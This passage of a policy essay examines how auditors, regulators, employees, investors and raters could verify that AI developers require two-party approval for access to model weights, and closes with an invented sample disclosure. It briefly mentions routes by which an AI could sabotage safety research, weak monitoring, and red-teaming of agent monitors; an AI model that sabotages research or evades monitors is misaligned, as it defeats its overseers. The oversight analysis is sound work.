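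If Anthropic allowed it, METR could quickly say whether any of the caveats redacted from the August 2026 Risk Report concerns two-party approval. The team's members have company laptops and accounts, so one of them could also help with the supervised attempt by trying to open a dummy weight file alone.

METR's earlier reviews had a different purpose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which some people had mistaken for audits, as informal pilots or research collaborations that were done under confidentiality agreements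 and did not provide "meaningful oversight".

None of the titles in METR's *Updates*, its list of publications up to November 5, 2026, concerns access to weights. The closest precedent is from March, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both companies have therefore let outsiders attack internal defenses and publicly report weaknesses, which is much of what a test of two-party control would require.

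Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. It adds that embedded evaluators in general can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which could include its commitment on weights. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

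Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so this isn't unusual. METR depends less on any one developer, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. By December 15, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

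OpenAI has taken a similar step. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The four organizations are best known for studying how models behave and how they work inside. Checking who can open a file is ordinary security auditing, so they might not try it even if their scope allowed it.

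### Government testers and regulators

Government testers have examined many models, but mostly to find out what the models can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers and has concentrated on national security since 2025. A developer could invite either body to test its approval system, but neither body can require a developer to allow such a test.

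The US government doesn't need to inspect anything to stop a company from offering a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, Fable 5, under an export-control directive. Such an order doesn't reveal how many people must approve copying the weights.

The European Commission has the strongest legal claim to see how developers control access to their model weights. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 91, the Commission may request any information it needs to judge whether a provider complies, which should cover permission settings, approval records and storage logs. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access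 through technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

These powers still have gaps. The Act doesn't require two-party control, so the Commission would be asking about it as one way to reach adequate security. The articles on general-purpose models don't expressly mention inspections at a provider's offices, so the Commission might need the developer's cooperation to watch an engineer try to open a file. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it could announce that a company's security was inadequate while keeping most of the evidence confidential.

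California and New York rely mainly on what developers publish and report. Neither state's AI law sets up routine inspections of weight security, although rules written by New York's Department of Financial Services may change that. Both attorneys general can demand documents in an investigation, but they first need a reason to suspect a violation. If a developer's published framework requires two approvers, they can check the developer's records against that requirement. The incident reports and risk summaries that California receives are exempt from its public records law, so the state could learn of a problem without the public hearing about it.

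### Employees and investors

An engineer who has opened the weights alone knows, without an audit, that the two-party rule doesn't always prevent solo access. Employees also see things that logs don't record, such as a manager telling someone to approve a request without reading it. But an employee may know only one team's habits, and may not know that another system would have stopped a copy of the weights from leaving.

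California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A security engineer who runs the approval system probably qualifies, but a researcher who notices a bypass may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

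In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update to its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something is a breach. An informal route suits two-party control because an engineer who reads the weights under an old permission may not know whether the rule allows it. But a company's culture can undo a good policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

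Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material. An incident in which an engineer opened the files alone and took nothing probably wouldn't be, so the absence of a disclosure is weak evidence that the second approval works.

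The same rules require an annual description of how the company manages cybersecurity risks, including whether it uses outside assessors. The company doesn't have to list its controls, but if it claims that two people must approve access to weights, the claim has to be true. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, the supplier whose updates attackers had tampered with, partly over a security statement on its website. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the SEC pursue the allegation that the statement had misrepresented the company's access controls. The SEC dropped the suit in 2025 before a verdict, but the case shows that a web page about security can become evidence in a securities case.

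Listing also helps whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC can pay a reward if a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. An Anthropic employee who knew that a filing misdescribed the approval rule could now also report it to the SEC. These protections help much less with a weakness that the company has never described to investors.

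### Outside ratings and expert estimates

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a panel of seven experts who worked from public material and a company survey rather than inspections. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and the others a D+ or lower. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't.

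The index has no separate indicator for weight security. Its indicators include dangerous-capability tests, bug bounties and whistleblowing, and the survey has sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Readers can use the index to compare how openly companies describe their safety work, or to see which have published a framework. It can't show that a storage system blocks an engineer acting alone from accessing the weights. A company with an excellent but undisclosed approval system could score below one that describes a weak system at length.

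The index itself reports that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how the companies behave, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, also relies largely on published documents. If both organizations praised a company's promise of two-party control, they would be judging the same published statement, so a reader shouldn't count their agreement as two checks.

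Expert estimates draw on private knowledge, which makes them more informative but harder to check. Thiergart estimated in *Security* in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies' security staff, so this is a well-informed guess. But Thiergart said that nobody had stated this publicly, and the estimate is now eighteen months old.

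Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, but didn't name the companies. That would be hard to reconcile with SL3's limits on where copies may be kept. Thiergart expected this to become less common.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

Developers have two main reasons for keeping outsiders away from their security. The obvious one is that details help attackers. Lists of approvers and of open bypasses are the clearest examples. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

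The other reason is that every assessor is one more person to bribe or hack. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, name seven kinds of risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. METR (2026) reports that it was targeted twice that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses.

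In the earlier calculation, the chance of a successful attack was 26% with 50 accounts and a required second approver. Adding six assessors who can also request and approve access would raise it to about 31%. It would stay at 26% if the assessors couldn't reach the weights, and they don't need to reach them to assess two-party control. The main tests use a dummy file, the permission settings and the logs, all of which assessors can read on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

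The argument for withholding details is strong for some facts and weak for others. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key is secret. By the same reasoning, an approval system should stay secure even if people know that it requires two approvals. Names, network addresses and unfixed vulnerabilities are more like the key, and a developer is right to hide them. It can still report a vulnerability after fixing it, as software companies routinely do.

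The usual compromise is a confidential inspection followed by a short public finding, and AI developers already use it for other risks. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received an unredacted Anthropic risk report and 110 pages of extra material, then got answers to more than 70 further questions over two months. It published whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons. METR says its review of a 2025 pilot report found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, it compared the public and unredacted versions of another Anthropic report against set criteria (METR, 2026).

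A reader with access to the unredacted text can reach a different view from the public's. 春夏冬 writes that the unredacted August report led METR to think that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker. METR recommended that Anthropic release four of the facts it had withheld. Seeing the hidden caveats on weight security could likewise change an expert's view of that security.

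Redaction can also leave the public with little more than the expert's word. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced that month. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on the redacted evidence.

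Withholding evidence would matter less for two-party control. Whether AI is speeding up research is a matter of judgment, so readers need to see the evidence. Whether one engineer could open a file is a much simpler question, and a competent tester's one-line answer is useful even if every log is withheld. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. That seems right about the danger of losing control of AI, but a claim that the weights need two approvals can be checked, at least once the company has said which acts and copies it covers.

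Secure access schemes are meant to make inspection safer. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from leading developers, and built a matrix of six types of access and their seven risks. They rated the severity of each risk so that a developer can apply strict controls to the serious risks and looser ones to the rest. The controls can be technical, procedural or contractual, and the scheme specifies whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. It draws on principles such as giving the least access necessary and ending it after a set time, which also underlie two-party control.

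METR (2026) says it applies similar ideas to itself. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames.

Google supported the RUSI project, which gives a developer some influence over the terms of debate but doesn't discredit the scheme. The scheme would need some changes to work for checking two-party control, because it concerns the evaluation of models and leaves out government regulators. Its fullest level, "white-box" access, means seeing the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. An assessor would need almost none of these, but would need the access logs. The developer would hand over less of its most valuable property, so a refusal would be harder to justify on security grounds.

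### A minimum public statement

A developer could tell the public what it needs to know in about 200 words. Here is an invented example.

> From January 1 to June 30, 2027, our systems required two people, the requester and one approver, before anyone could read, copy or alter the weights of our unreleased models, or change the code and settings that control access to them. The rule applies to all copies, including backups and copies at cloud providers. Automated jobs read the weights without individual approval, but starting or changing such a job takes two people. An outside security firm, which we name below, tested the rule for three weeks in May. Starting from the account of an engineer who may request access, it found one way to read the weights alone, through a backup account. We closed that route on June 12, and the firm confirmed the fix. The firm also compared all 3,400 reads by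 employees' accounts with our approval records. A second person had approved 3,391. Of the other nine, six were recorded emergencies and three used the backup account for maintenance. We paid the firm. It chose its own tests, saw every log it asked for except those of one cloud provider, and agrees with this statement.

The opening paragraph defines which acts and copies the rule covers, so a reader can tell whether a later incident broke it. It also specifies whether the requester counts as one of the two people. The dates matter because a company may change its system soon after a test. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports would be a natural place to update the statement.

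The account of the backup makes the statement more credible. If every such statement reported a perfect result, readers couldn't tell whether the control was strong or the tester was timid. The counts show how often staff got around the rule, and they would tell an attacker almost nothing, because the route is now closed and the statement names no person or system. The provider's missing logs leave a gap, but readers who know about it can discount the result accordingly. They can't do that when a company says only that outside experts have reviewed its security.

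The tester needs the right to object publicly if the developer shortens or softens the text. Otherwise, the developer could cut the sentence about the backup and keep the tester's name on the rest. METR's terms with Anthropic come close to giving it this right, because METR may say what access and information it received.

A developer that has never had an outside test could publish the opening paragraph and add, "Nobody outside the company has tested this." The statement would come without evidence, but it would be more precise than any Anthropic or OpenAI has made so far, and employees, regulators and investors could check it against what they know.
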